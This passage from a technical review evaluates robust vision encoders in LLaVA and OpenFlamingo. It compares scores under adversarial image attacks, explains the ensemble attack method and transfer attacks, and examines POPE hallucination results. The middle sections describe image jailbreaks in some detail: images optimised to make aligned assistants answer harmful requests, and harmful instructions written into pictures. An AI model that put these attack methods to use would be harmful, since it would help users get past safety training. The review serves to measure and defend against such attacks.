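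FARE-4's lead on captions has more to do with its performance on ordinary images than with greater resistance to attack. On COCO, LLaVA with TeCoA-4 starts from a clean score of 88.3 and keeps 35.3 at 4/255, which is 40%. With FARE-4 it starts from 102.4 and also keeps 40%. On the other three datasets, TeCoA-4 keeps the larger share:

| Share of the clean score left at 4/255 | COCO | Flickr30k | TextVQA | VQAv2 |
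|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA-4 | 40% | 40% | 45% | 50% |
| FARE-4 | 40% | 37% | 39% | 45% |

This fits FARE's aim of keeping the vectors close to the ones LLaVA was trained on. Users care about the quality of the final caption, so FARE-4 is still the better choice for captioning. But the figures don't show that FARE's loss makes an encoder harder to attack.

OpenFlamingo gives TeCoA somewhat better results. Its scores at 4/255 were as follows.

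| Encoder | COCO | Flickr30k | TextVQA | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA-2 | 21.2 | 9.5 | 2.1 | 20.5 |
| FARE-2 | 19.5 | 8.9 | 1.9 | 17.2 |
| TeCoA-4 | 21.6 | 10.3 | 1.8 | 21.3 |
| FARE-4 | 22.8 | 10.5 | 2.9 | 21.0 |

TeCoA-2 beats FARE-2 on all four datasets here, while in LLaVA it loses to FARE-2 on all four, mostly by small margins. Both encoders were trained at 2/255, so an attack at 4/255 is twice as strong as any used in their training. With the smaller ViT-B/32 encoders, FARE had already held up less well than TeCoA against attacks beyond its training budget. Schlarmann and colleagues found the same when they used the ViT-L/14 encoders as zero-shot classifiers on 13 datasets. At 4/255, TeCoA-2 averaged 27.0% and FARE-2 20.5%, while TeCoA-4 and FARE-4 were about equal, at 31.9% and 32.4%. FARE-2's better clean performance is therefore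 not a good reason for someone who expects attacks of up to 4/255 to choose it.

For attacks of up to 2/255, the best encoder depends on the assistant. In OpenFlamingo, FARE-2 has the best score on every dataset, scoring 34.2 on COCO compared with 30.9 for FARE-4. In LLaVA, FARE-4 has the best score on every dataset except VQAv2, where TeCoA-4 is slightly ahead.

OpenFlamingo also keeps less of its clean performance under attack than LLaVA does. With FARE-4 it retains 31% of its clean COCO score at 4/255, and its TextVQA accuracy is close to zero with any of the encoders. A robust encoder therefore doesn't protect every assistant equally, but the cause is unclear from this comparison because the two assistants differ in their language models, their connecting layers and which of the encoder's vectors they use.

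### How the ensemble attack works

An assistant's score under attack is an upper limit on its robustness, because PGD and its variants search for a harmful change to the image and may miss the worst one. If LLaVA scores 40.9 under one attack, a stronger attack might lower that score. A comparison between encoders is therefore only as reliable as the attack used, and Schlarmann and colleagues built a new attack for their evaluation.

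For captions, the ensemble attack uses the five captions that human annotators wrote for each image. It starts with the first and runs 100 steps of APGD to make the assistant as unlikely as possible to produce that caption. The assistant then captions the altered image, and the program computes the CIDEr score. If the score is below 10 on COCO, or below 2 on Flickr30k, the program counts the image as broken and stops attacking it. Both thresholds are less than a tenth of what LLaVA scores with the original CLIP. The remaining images go through the same procedure with the second human caption, and so on through all five.

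Using several captions matters because there are many correct ways to describe a picture. An attack that makes "a man riding a horse on the beach" very unlikely may still let the assistant write about a person on horseback by the sea, which would earn a good CIDEr score. With five captions, the attacker can make a separate attempt against each one, and only one attempt has to work.

These first runs use half precision, which stores each number in 16 bits. This is fast, but it rounds the gradients. For each image that is still unbroken, the program finds the human caption whose attack did the most damage and runs APGD against it once more in single precision, with 32 bits per number, starting from the altered image that the earlier attack produced.

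For questions, the procedure uses the five most frequent of the annotators' ten answers, and an image counts as broken only when its score is zero. The attack then adds targeted runs in single precision. The first tries to make the assistant answer "Maybe", and the second tries to make it answer "Word". These answers are hardly ever correct, so giving one usually results in a score of zero. The second run was unnecessary on TextVQA.

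Schlarmann and colleagues compared this procedure with the single attack that Schlarmann and Hein used in 2023, testing both on OpenFlamingo with 200 samples from each of two datasets. The COCO scores are below, with running times averaged over all the settings they tried.

| Attack | CLIP, 2/255 | CLIP, 4/255 | FARE-4, 2/255 | FARE-4, 4/255 | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attack (2023) | 5.7 | 2.9 | 67.9 | 55.6 | 5 h 8 min |
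| Ensemble attack (2024) | 1.3 | 1.1 | 30.4 | 21.7 | 40 min |

The choice of attack greatly changes the result for FARE-4 but makes no practical difference for the original CLIP, because both attacks leave its captions worthless. OpenFlamingo with FARE-4 scores 74.1 on clean COCO images and seems to keep three quarters of that under the single attack at 4/255. Under the ensemble attack it scores 21.7, less than a third of its clean score. The main results give 22.8 instead of 21.7 because this comparison used fewer images. On VQAv2 the difference is smaller but still large, with 29.8% under the single attack and 21.4% under the ensemble.

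Testing an attack on an undefended model does not show that it is strong enough to evaluate a robust one. The original CLIP is so fragile that almost any search finds a harmful change to the image. With a robust encoder, harmful changes are probably rarer, and the choice of reference caption and the precision of the gradients begin to affect whether the attack finds one. A weak attack will therefore exaggerate the benefit of the defence, even if it reduces the undefended assistant's score to zero.

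The ensemble attack is about eight times faster than the older one, but it is probably not the strongest possible attack. Its thresholds save time by stopping the search once a caption is bad enough, so some of the counted images could have scored lower.

### Repeat measurements in 2025 and 2026

Hashmat Shadab Malik and colleagues measured FARE-4 again in LLaVA-1.5-7B in two later papers. In 2026, they attacked 500 images from each of six datasets. Under the ensemble attack at 8/255, LLaVA with FARE-4 averaged 13.0 CIDEr on captions and 14.2% accuracy on questions. With the original CLIP, it averaged 1.1 CIDEr and 0% accuracy.

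These figures look much worse than those of 2024, partly because of which datasets are averaged. The captioning score of 13.0 covers COCO and Flickr30k, where scores are lower even on clean images. On COCO alone, it is 17.9. The question-answering average covers VQAv2, TextVQA, and two datasets that the 2024 evaluation did not use, OK-VQA and VizWiz. On VQAv2 alone, accuracy is 19.1%.

The COCO scores that the three papers report for LLaVA with FARE-4 make the rest of the difference easier to see.

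| Attack and source | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) | 57.1 | 40.9 | – |
| Ensemble, Malik and colleagues (2025) | 54.5 | 35.1 | 18.0 |
| Ensemble, Malik and colleagues (2026) | – | – | 17.9 |
| Single APGD, Malik and colleagues (2025) | 69.6 | 61.1 | 46.7 |
| Single APGD, Malik and colleagues (2026) | – | 67.2 | 48.6 |

Most of the drop comes from the larger attack budget. In the 2025 series, the score falls from 35.1 to 18.0 when the budget doubles from 4/255, which FARE-4 was trained against, to 8/255. The larger change is also less of a threat to an unsuspecting user because it is easier to see. Schlarmann and colleagues judged that a person paying close attention might notice a change of 4/255. At 2/255 and 4/255, the 2025 scores are a little lower than the original ones but follow the same pattern. The VQAv2 results at 4/255 are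 also close, at 30.5% in 2024 and 28.9% in 2025. The 2026 figures therefore don't show that the 2024 results were mistaken.

The scores in the table also depend heavily on the attack. In the 2026 paper, single APGD runs for 100 steps in half precision against one human caption. Under this attack at 8/255, FARE-4 scores 48.6, which is higher than its score under the ensemble at 4/255. Comparing this 48.6 with the 40.9 from 2024 would wrongly suggest that FARE-4 had improved. On questions, a single attack can even make the undefended assistant look partly robust. LLaVA with the original CLIP scored 26.3% on VQAv2 under single APGD at 8/255, but 0% under the ensemble.

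Resolution is another difference. For the 2026 paper, Malik and colleagues used the official code to train a new FARE-4 on images of 336 × 336 pixels instead of 224 × 224, to match the version of CLIP they compared it with. Larger images give the assistant more detail to use, but they also give the attacker more than twice as many color values to change. Nobody in these papers varied resolution alone, so its effect is unknown, but the nearly identical ensemble scores at 8/255 in 2025 and 2026 suggest it is small.

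### Did the 2026 paper test a swap?

It is less clear whether the 2026 figures describe a swap. In their abstract, Malik and colleagues claim that their method beats "plug-and-play baselines" by 28 CIDEr points on captions and 11.7 points on questions. These are exactly the gaps between their encoder and FARE-4 in the main results, which suggests that they swapped FARE-4 into a finished LLaVA. But when they present those results, they say all the assistants went through LLaVA's standard two-stage training. "Plug-and-play" may only describe the use that others designed FARE for.

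The clean scores weakly suggest that the 2026 results came from a swap. In those results, LLaVA scores 10% lower on clean COCO images with FARE-4 than with the original CLIP. The loss was 11% after the 2024 swap, but only 7% when the same group fully fine-tuned LLaVA around FARE-4. However, for the main 2026 experiments the group trained the language model with LoRA, which needs less compute because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. LoRA may have adapted LLaVA less well to FARE-4, which could also explain the larger loss, so it remains unclear whether the 2026 results came from a swap.

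The 2025 scores more likely come from retrained models. The appendix to the 2026 paper repeats the single-attack scores from *Robust-LLaVA* and explains that they come from full fine-tuning of LLaVA around each encoder. The ensemble scores probably come from the same version, since the clean COCO scores in the two sets are within a point of each other.

There is no sign in the scores that retraining the language model to work with FARE-4 makes the assistant more robust. At 4/255, an assistant that was probably retrained this way scored 35.1, while another group's plain swap scored 40.9. Small differences in the attack or the sample could account for that gap. Malik and colleagues attribute the low scores to FARE's requirement that its vectors stay close to CLIP's. That is plausible, but the encoders that did better in their tests had also gone through adversarial training on far more data,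 so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

### Images made on a different model

All the results so far assume an attacker who can compute gradients through the defended assistant. To test transfer attacks, Schlarmann and colleagues took the COCO images they had altered at 4/255 to fool assistants with the original CLIP, and gave them to other assistants without further changes.

Adversarial images transferred well between undefended assistants. Those made on OpenFlamingo cut LLaVA's score to 25.5, and those made on LLaVA cut OpenFlamingo's to 8.3. The two assistants have different language models and connecting layers but the same encoder, so that is the obvious explanation for the transfer. With FARE-4, LLaVA scored 108.8 on the images made on OpenFlamingo and 105.3 on those made on LLaVA with the original CLIP. With TeCoA-4, it scored 93.5 and 95.7.

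The score of 108.8 on the transferred images is higher than FARE-4's clean score of 102.4, but the clean score covers all the images and the attack covers only 500. Those 500 were probably a little easier than the rest, since the other robust encoders also scored above their clean averages on them. The transferred images don't seem to harm FARE-4 noticeably. The white-box attack probably lowers the score of LLaVA with FARE-4 by slightly more than the 60% calculated above, because its clean score on the same 500 images would be closer to 108 than to 102.

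Malik and colleagues later ran the same kind of test on LLaVA models that they had fully fine-tuned around each encoder. With attack images made on the original CLIP, LLaVA with FARE-4 scored 117.4 on COCO at 4/255 and 114.1 at 8/255. Images made on two large encoders that were adversarially trained from the start did somewhat more damage, but LLaVA with FARE-4 still scored 96.6 and 100.2 at 8/255. All the assistants had the same language model, so sharing one did little to help the images transfer.

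Transfer worked better in the opposite direction. Attack images made on LLaVA with FARE-4 lowered the score of LLaVA with the original CLIP to 88.8 at 4/255 and 44.9 at 8/255. This may be because changes that fool a robust encoder have to alter the picture's visible content to some degree, which also affects other encoders. An attacker who doesn't know which encoder an assistant uses might therefore do better making images on FARE-4 than on CLIP, though at these budgets an attack made directly on CLIP does far more harm to assistants that use it.

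The good transfer results apply only when the attacker computes the images on a different encoder from the one the assistant uses. Schlarmann and colleagues have published their robust encoders, so an attacker who suspects that an assistant uses FARE-4 can download it and compute the images on it. They did not test images made on one assistant with FARE-4 against another. Since attack images made with the original CLIP transfer so well between LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, it would be unwise to assume that those made with FARE-4 do not. The white-box scores are the safer guide to the robustness of an assistant whose encoder is publicly known.

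An attacker may also know the model but not what the user will ask. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik and colleagues changed the prompt that accompanied the attacked COCO images. Putting a random sentence before the usual prompt raised LLaVA's score with FARE-4 from about 35 to 47 at 4/255, and from 19 to 28 at 8/255. With the original CLIP, the same change raised the score only from 3 to 5 at 4/255. Warning the assistant that the image might contain adversarial changes raised the FARE-4 score to 40.8 at 4/255, and saying that it certainly did raised it to 42.6. Since a random sentence helped more than either warning, the gains probably came from changing the prompt rather than from what the warnings said. The attack had probably been fitted to one exact prompt and worked less well with others. An attacker who expects this could compute the image against many prompts at once, which might remove part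 of FARE-4's apparent gain.

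## Does a robust encoder stop jailbreaks delivered through images?

A jailbreak image also needs to work with many prompts. Developers train assistants to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a violent crime, and a jailbreak is an input that gets the assistant to comply anyway. In an image jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who types the harmful request and attaches a picture that makes a refusal less likely.

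Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, showed that a single picture can jailbreak an assistant for a wide range of requests. They tested MiniGPT-4, which was built on the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, the language model that LLaVA-1.5 also uses. They used gradients to alter a photograph of a panda so that the assistant became more likely to produce a small set of derogatory sentences, then attached the picture to 40 harmful requests, some on subjects those sentences didn't cover. On requests about violence and crime, the share of harmful answers rose from 50.1% with an unaltered picture to 80.0% when each pixel could change by at most 16/255. On disinformation, it rose from 48.9% to 58.9% under the same limit, and to 91.1% with no limit.

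Qi and colleagues compare image jailbreaks to prompt tuning, in which developers adapt a language model by optimising its input instead of its weights. The assistant receives image vectors in the same input as the words of the request, so a well-chosen image can act as a prompt that no one could have typed. Because the vision encoder produces all of those vectors, an encoder that keeps a tampered image's vectors close to the original's should limit what an attacker can feed to the language model.

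Safety training of the language model doesn't make up for a fragile encoder. Qi and colleagues also tested models on the 1,225 most challenging prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. Without an attack, MiniGPT-4 produced toxic text for 34.8% of them, and a version of LLaVA built on Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had trained more thoroughly to refuse, did so for 9.2%. An altered image raised LLaVA's rate to 52.3%. The problem has persisted since, and *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) still lists jailbreaks among the possible effects of a perturbed image.

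### What the swap removes and what it leaves

Schlarmann and colleagues ran Qi's attack on the seven-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with three encoders. They computed a separate image for each encoder and budget, using gradients through that encoder, and paired each image with 40 harmful prompts. These are the numbers of prompts that drew a harmful answer.

| Encoder | No attack | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
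|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 12 | 24 | 28 | 36 |
| TeCoA-4 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 23 |
| FARE-4 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 23 |

Subtracting the first column from the others gives the number of harmful answers that the altered image adds. At 16/255, the altered image adds 12 with the original CLIP, 2 with FARE-4 and none with TeCoA-4. At 64/255, it adds 24, 10 and 9 respectively. FARE-4 removes more than 80% of the added harm at 16/255 and 32/255, and a little under 60% at 64/255.

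The swap does not reduce the harmful answers that LLaVA gives without an attack. When the attached picture is ordinary, LLaVA gives harmful answers to about a third of the 40 prompts with any of the three encoders, including 13 with FARE-4. These answers come from Vicuna, which never learned to refuse such requests reliably. FARE is trained to give Vicuna nearly the same vectors for an ordinary picture as the original CLIP does, so the swap should not make Vicuna refuse more often.

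Cleaning the image, like making the encoder robust, can undo the attacker's changes but can't make the language model itself safer. Qi and colleagues tested DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then uses an image-generating model to restore a clean version. It reduced MiniGPT-4's toxicity rate under an unlimited attack from 66.0% to between 31.0% and 33.8%, depending on the amount of noise. That is close to the 34.8% rate with an unaltered picture.

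FARE-4 holds up surprisingly well against jailbreaks at 32/255, eight times the perturbation size it was trained for, given that LLaVA's captions with FARE-4 are already poor under attack at 8/255. This may be because almost any large change to the vectors will spoil a caption, while a jailbreak needs a change that makes Vicuna comply. Another possible reason is that the attack was too weak to find such a change.

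At 64/255, the robust encoders offer little protection on prompts asking for attacks on an identity group, where harmful answers rise from 3 to 9 out of 11 with FARE-4 and from 3 to 10 with TeCoA-4. On prompts about crime, harmful answers rise from 1 to 9 out of 13 with the original CLIP, but only from 1 to 2 with FARE-4 and not at all with TeCoA-4. The attack images were optimised to produce a set of sentences that mostly attack identity groups. With a robust encoder, a strong attack image apparently still pushes Vicuna towards that kind of text, but the effect spreads less to other kinds of harm. The test doesn't show what an image optimised for a different kind of harm would do.

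### How much can 40 prompts settle?

Forty prompts are a small sample. If a share $p$ of $n$ prompts draws a harmful answer, an approximate 95% interval for the underlying rate is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 16/255, FARE-4 has 15 harmful answers out of 40 and the original CLIP has 24, which gives

$$0.375 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.375 \times 0.625}{40}} = 0.375 \pm 0.150$$

$$0.600 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.600 \times 0.400}{40}} = 0.600 \pm 0.152$$

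The rate with FARE-4 could thus be from about 22% to 53%, and the rate with the original CLIP from 45% to 75%. These intervals overlap, but that alone doesn't mean the encoders are equally good. The difference between the rates is 22.5 points, with an interval of about 1 to 44 points calculated in the same way. The swap may prevent hardly any harmful answers at this budget, or it may prevent most of them. The evidence is better at 64/255, where the difference is 32.5 points and the interval is 15 to 50. The test can't show whether TeCoA-4 or FARE-4 is better, because their results never differ by more than two prompts.

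This calculation is rough. It treats the prompts for the two encoders as separate samples, although both were tested on the same 40, and a prompt-by-prompt comparison might narrow the interval. It also ignores variation between runs of the attack, which could widen the interval. All 40 answers for a given encoder and budget depend on one altered image, and another run would have produced a different image, perhaps a much more or less effective one.

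Schlarmann and colleagues call the test preliminary and warn that it "might overestimate robustness". The warning is worth taking seriously because, in the caption tests, the ensemble attack more than halved the scores that OpenFlamingo with FARE-4 had kept under the 2023 attack. Qi's method was also developed on undefended assistants, and Schlarmann and colleagues didn't try to improve it for robust ones. An attacker who did might well get more than 15 harmful answers.

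### Tests with images made on another model

In *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks*, Hossain and Imteaj (2024) compared FARE-4 with their own encoder, Sim-CLIP+, which is trained to keep the vectors of clean and tampered images pointing in the same direction. They put both into two versions of LLaVA, one with Vicuna-7B and one with Llama-2-13B-Chat. They also tested JailGuard, a defence that makes several altered copies of an input and compares the assistant's responses to them.

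One of their attacks, ImgJP, computes a single image to use with many requests. They made the image on MiniGPT-4 at 16/255 and tried it with 25 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Language model | Original CLIP | CLIP with JailGuard | FARE-4 | Sim-CLIP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 28.0 | 21.0 | 18.3 | 15.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 34.0 | 26.0 | 24.0 | 19.3 |

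The encoders rank in the same order with both language models, but the differences are small. With 25 requests, each is worth 4 points, so FARE-4 prevents two or three more harmful answers than the original CLIP, and Sim-CLIP+ prevents about one more than FARE-4. Hossain and Imteaj give no success rate for unaltered images, so the language model may have granted some or all of the remaining requests even without an altered image. Their scoring also counts an irrelevant answer as a failed attack, so an encoder can look safer by making the assistant less useful.

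They also ran Qi's attack, which they call VisualAdv, with 100 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They measured the share of outputs with each of six toxic attributes and the share with any of them, then averaged the seven figures. The paper reports that FARE-4 did worse than the original CLIP in the Llama-2 version at 16/255, with an average of 21.0% compared with 20.8%. This looks like an arithmetical error, because the seven figures for the original CLIP add up to 150, which makes their average 21.4%, slightly above FARE-4's. Those seven figures can't all be right either, since 48% of the outputs count as toxic but only 43% as having any of the six attributes, which include toxicity. At most, this comparison shows that FARE-4 made no clear difference there.

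FARE-4 did much better at 128/255, a budget that lets each pixel value move by up to half its range. It lowered the average from 30.4% to 15.2% in the Llama-2 version and from 37.0% to 25.1% in the Vicuna version. Sim-CLIP+ reached 14.2% and 23.4%, respectively.

However, these results are for transfer attacks. Hossain and Imteaj made only two VisualAdv images, one for each budget, on LLaVA with Llama-2 and used them against every encoder, so they never computed an image specifically for FARE-4 or Sim-CLIP+. Caption attacks made on the original CLIP hardly affect LLaVA with FARE-4, and the VisualAdv images probably transferred poorly too. In the Llama-2 version with Sim-CLIP+, 34% of the outputs had at least one toxic attribute at both 16/255 and 128/255. One would expect the same rate at both budgets if the image no longer had any effect and only the language model's own toxicity remained.

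*SLADE* (Hossain and Imteaj, 2025), a paper on a later encoder, again reports VisualAdv results for LLaVA-13B at 16/255. SLADE's average toxicity is 14.1%, compared with 17.2% for TeCoA-4 and 21.0% for FARE-4. However, SLADE's results match those published for Sim-CLIP+ in 2024 to the decimal in all eight columns, which is unlikely to happen by chance with two different encoders. The rows for the original CLIP, FARE-4 and JailGuard are also identical, although the 2025 paper says the images came from MiniGPT-4 and the 2024 paper says they came from LLaVA. Until someone explains the match or repeats the test, it is safer not to count SLADE's figures as a separate measurement.

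### White-box attacks with larger changes

Malik and colleagues gave robust encoders a harder test in 2026. They ran VisualAdv as a white-box attack at three attack budgets, paired the images with about 1,200 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and counted toxic outputs with an automatic classifier. Besides FARE-4 and Sim-CLIP-4, they tested two assistants built on an encoder with large-scale adversarial pretraining. They trained LLaVA around the new encoder for both assistants, and included attacked images in the training for one of them.

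| Assistant | 16/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with original CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| LLaVA with FARE-4 | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| LLaVA with Sim-CLIP-4 | 238 | 422 | 454 |
| Retrained around a robust encoder | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| Retrained with attacked images as well | 196 | 252 | 261 |

At 16/255, FARE-4 cuts the number of toxic outputs by about half, and with this many prompts the drop is far too large to be explained by the choice of prompts. At 64/255, FARE-4 leaves 59% of the original CLIP's toxic outputs, which agrees well with the earlier test on 40 prompts, where it left 64% of the harmful answers.

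At 128/255, FARE-4 no longer has an advantage. LLaVA gives toxic outputs for 626 prompts with FARE-4 and 541 with the original CLIP. This difference may not mean that FARE-4 is worse, because the counts also depend on how well each attack run went. With the original CLIP, the count falls from 573 at 16/255 to 503 at 64/255, although a perfect attack could never do worse with the larger budget, which allows every image that the smaller one does. That drop of 70 is close to FARE-4's excess of 85 at 128/255. The results therefore show no protection from FARE-4 at this budget, but they don't establish that it does harm.

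This result seems to contradict Hossain and Imteaj, who found that FARE-4 halved toxicity at the same budget in one of their assistants. The most likely explanation is that the attackers had different levels of access. Malik and colleagues computed their images on the assistant they were attacking, while Hossain and Imteaj used the same images for every encoder. The white-box result at 128/255 is more relevant to an assistant known to use FARE-4, because anyone can download FARE-4 and a user who wants a jailbreak doesn't care how odd the image looks.

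The two retrained assistants do better at every budget, and their counts barely change between 64/255 and 128/255. At 128/255 they produce fewer than half as many toxic outputs as LLaVA with FARE-4. Malik and colleagues conclude that visual robustness carries over to jailbreaks without any training on jailbreaks, and the comparison with the original CLIP supports them. What their table lacks is a row for unaltered images. Without one, it is impossible to say how many of the 196 toxic outputs in the best case come from the attack and how many from the language model. The retraining also changed the language model, so the two assistants may have been less inclined to toxic text to begin with. (As with the captions, it isn't clear whether FARE-4 in this table was a swap or had LLaVA trained around it.)

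### Jailbreaks that use ordinary images

A user can jailbreak an assistant without adversarial perturbations by writing the harmful request in the picture as text. An assistant that would refuse the request if it were typed may then comply. In *Attack as Defense*, Li, Wang and Fang (2025) list these typographic images alongside adversarial perturbations as effective ways around a language model's defences. They locate the main weakness in the connection between the vision encoder and the language model, because signs of harm in the image don't reliably trigger the language model's learned refusals.

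The training objectives of the robust encoders do not address this problem. If the clean image shows a harmful instruction, a perfect FARE encoder would produce exactly the same vectors as the original CLIP, so Vicuna would receive the same input and the jailbreak would work just as well. The objective in *Sim-CLIP* (Hossain and Imteaj, 2024) makes the vectors of a clean and a perturbed copy of an image agree, but both copies would show the same instruction. TeCoA compares images with the names of ImageNet's categories, which are unrelated to whether a written sentence is harmful.

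All of these methods define damage as the effect of small changes to an image, but in these jailbreaks the harm is in the image itself. To help the language model refuse, an encoder would have to treat some clean images differently from the original CLIP. That would require training on examples of harmful content, which none of these methods does. It would also make the encoder less similar to CLIP, and the swap depends on that similarity.

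Hossain and Imteaj's 2024 paper includes one relevant test, which uses an attack called HADES. Each HADES image combines words from the harmful instruction, a picture that an image generator made more harmful over several rounds, and an adversarial perturbation, which they computed on MiniGPT-4. The table gives the attack success rate for instructions about violence and for toxic ones.

| Defence | Vicuna-7B, violence | Vicuna-7B, toxic | Llama-2-13B, violence | Llama-2-13B, toxic |
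|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 96.0 | 92.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 |
| FARE-4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 74.5 | 76.3 |
| Sim-CLIP+ | 72.3 | 74.0 | 64.1 | 73.3 |
| JailGuard with original CLIP | 71.3 | 73.1 | 65.0 | 61.0 |

With FARE-4, about three quarters of the attacks still succeed. The robust encoders lower the success rate by 6 to 24 points, but HADES combines three ingredients, so the test can't show which of them the encoders weakened. The perturbation is the obvious candidate, since the encoders were trained to resist perturbations, but LLaVA also reads text in images less well after the swap, so it may have failed to read some of the instructions. In that case, part of the reduction comes from worse reading and would disappear with a robust encoder that read text better. A test with written instructions alone, on unperturbed images, would show how large that part is.

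An attacker can also optimise the text instead of the image. When Qi and colleagues tried this on MiniGPT-4, the toxicity rate rose from 34.8% to 54.8%, about as high as with an image altered at 16/255. The text attack took roughly 12 times as much computing as the image attack and was less reliable, since harmful answers to the requests about violence and crime became less common. Schlarmann and colleagues acknowledge that their method protects only the visual input and that the language side needs its own defence.

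## Does the swap make the assistant hallucinate more?

An assistant can also describe objects that aren't in a picture when nobody has tampered with it, which is called object hallucination. Early assistants did this often. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked the first version of LLaVA for short captions of COCO images, and 32.7% of the captions mentioned at least one absent object, compared with 13.0% for OSCAR, an older and smaller model.

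In four assistants, about half of the invented objects were among the ten most common in COCO, the source of most of the pictures in the assistants' instruction training. When a picture showed a dining table, more than half were among the ten objects that most often appear with one. The assistants seem to fill in objects that are common in such pictures. A robust encoder could make this worse if it gives the language model less distinct information about what the picture shows.

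### How POPE measures hallucination

The caption figures come from CHAIR, a score based on the objects a caption mentions that are absent from the image. The score depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for a brief description instead of a short caption, the share of mentioned objects that were absent rose from 10.5% to 18.8%. They therefore designed Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation (POPE), which uses only yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a car in the image?"

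They took 500 COCO images and wrote six questions for each, three about objects in the image and three about absent ones. POPE has three versions, which differ in how they choose the absent objects:

- The random version picks any objects that are not in the image.
- The popular version picks the objects that are most frequent in the whole dataset.
- The adversarial version picks the objects that most often appear together with those in the image.

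The main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are correct) and recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose an assistant is asked whether a picture shows each of six objects. The picture shows a table, a cup and an oven, but no chair, bottle or dog. The assistant answers "yes" for the table, the cup and the chair. Two of its three "yes" answers are correct, so precision is 2/3. It found two of the three objects in the picture, so recall is also 2/3. F1 is therefore 2/3, or 66.7 on the usual scale of 0 to 100.

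Another assistant answers "yes" to all six questions regardless of the image. Its precision is 1/2 and its recall is 1, which again gives an F1 of 66.7. The first LLaVA came close to this, answering "yes" to 99% of the adversarial questions and scoring 67.0.

### LLaVA's scores after the swap

Schlarmann and colleagues ran POPE on the seven-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 in 2024. These are the F1 scores.

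| Encoder | Random | Popular | Adversarial | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 85.9 | 85.1 | 82.6 | 84.5 |
| FARE-2 | 82.2 | 81.5 | 78.6 | 80.8 |
| FARE-4 | 77.8 | 77.0 | 74.0 | 76.3 |
| TeCoA-2 | 77.3 | 76.5 | 74.0 | 75.9 |
| TeCoA-4 | 73.3 | 73.0 | 70.2 | 72.2 |

Every robust encoder lowers the score. The mean falls by 3.7 points with FARE-2, 8.2 with FARE-4 and 12.3 with TeCoA-4. With about 3,000 questions in each version, chance might move a score by about a point. These losses are far larger than that, but the difference between FARE-4 and TeCoA-2 is smaller.

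FARE does better than TeCoA at the same training budget, but LLaVA makes more errors on POPE with either of them than with the original CLIP. The paper's introduction can easily give the opposite impression, because it says that FARE "leads to lower hallucination rate of LLaVA" and adds "compared to TeCoA" only at the end of the sentence, after another claim.

Schlarmann and colleagues attribute TeCoA's low scores to its general trouble with ordinary images. In one of their examples, a picture clearly shows many people. When asked about them, LLaVA answers correctly with the original CLIP and with FARE-4, but says "no" with TeCoA-4. In another example, LLaVA reports a knife that isn't there, whichever of the three encoders it uses.

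### Missed objects and invented objects

Overlooking a crowd is a different error from inventing a knife, and only the second is hallucination in the usual sense. F1 counts both. If an assistant finds a share $r$ of the present objects and says "yes" to a share $f$ of the absent ones, then with equal numbers of each

$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1 + r + f}$$

so a low score can come from a small $r$ or a large $f$. MiniGPT-4 produced both patterns in the tests by Li and colleagues. On the adversarial questions it missed 17% of the present objects and accepted 50% of the absent ones, for an F1 of 71.4. On a set of random questions built with an automatic labelling tool, it missed 36% and accepted 17%, and scored 71.1.

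Schlarmann and colleagues reported only F1, so nobody can read off which error the swap increases. The formula does show what the scores allow. Assume, purely for illustration, that LLaVA with the original CLIP finds 80% of the present objects. Its F1 scores then fix how many absent objects it accepts, and FARE-4's scores fit two very different accounts:

| Encoder | Present objects found | Random absent objects accepted | Adversarial absent objects accepted |
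|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 80% | 6% | 14% |
| FARE-4, if it misses more | 67% | 5% | 14% |
| FARE-4, if it finds as many | 80% | 26% | 36% |

In the second row, the swap doesn't make LLaVA hallucinate more in the strict sense, but LLaVA does overlook more. In the third row, LLaVA invents objects far more often than it did before the swap.

The first account, that LLaVA misses more objects, seems more likely. FARE-4 lowers LLaVA's POPE score by 8.1 points on the random version, 8.1 on the popular one and 8.6 on the adversarial one. TeCoA-4 lowers it by 12.6, 12.1 and 12.4 points. The assistants that Li and colleagues tested had nearly the same recall on all three versions, so differences between versions come almost entirely from the absent objects. If FARE-4 made LLaVA rely more on its expectations, the score should fall most on the adversarial version, where the absent objects are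 the most plausible. An increase in missed objects would lower all three scores about equally. An increase in invented ones would do so only if LLaVA began to accept unlikely objects about as readily as likely ones, which is possible but would be odd.

Captions may reveal hallucinations that POPE misses, since an assistant that can't make out an object still has to write something. For one unperturbed photograph, LLaVA with the original CLIP described a group of people in a boat on a river. With FARE-4, it described them pulling a sled with a dog in the back. In POPE, the same confusion might appear only as a "no" to the question about a boat, because there may be no question about a sled. A CHAIR score would show how common invented objects are in captions written with FARE-4, but the 2024 evaluation did not include one.

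### Is robustness itself to blame?

Two later papers repeated the POPE test and added assistants trained with a robust encoder. The table gives mean F1 scores, with a range where a paper tested two variants.

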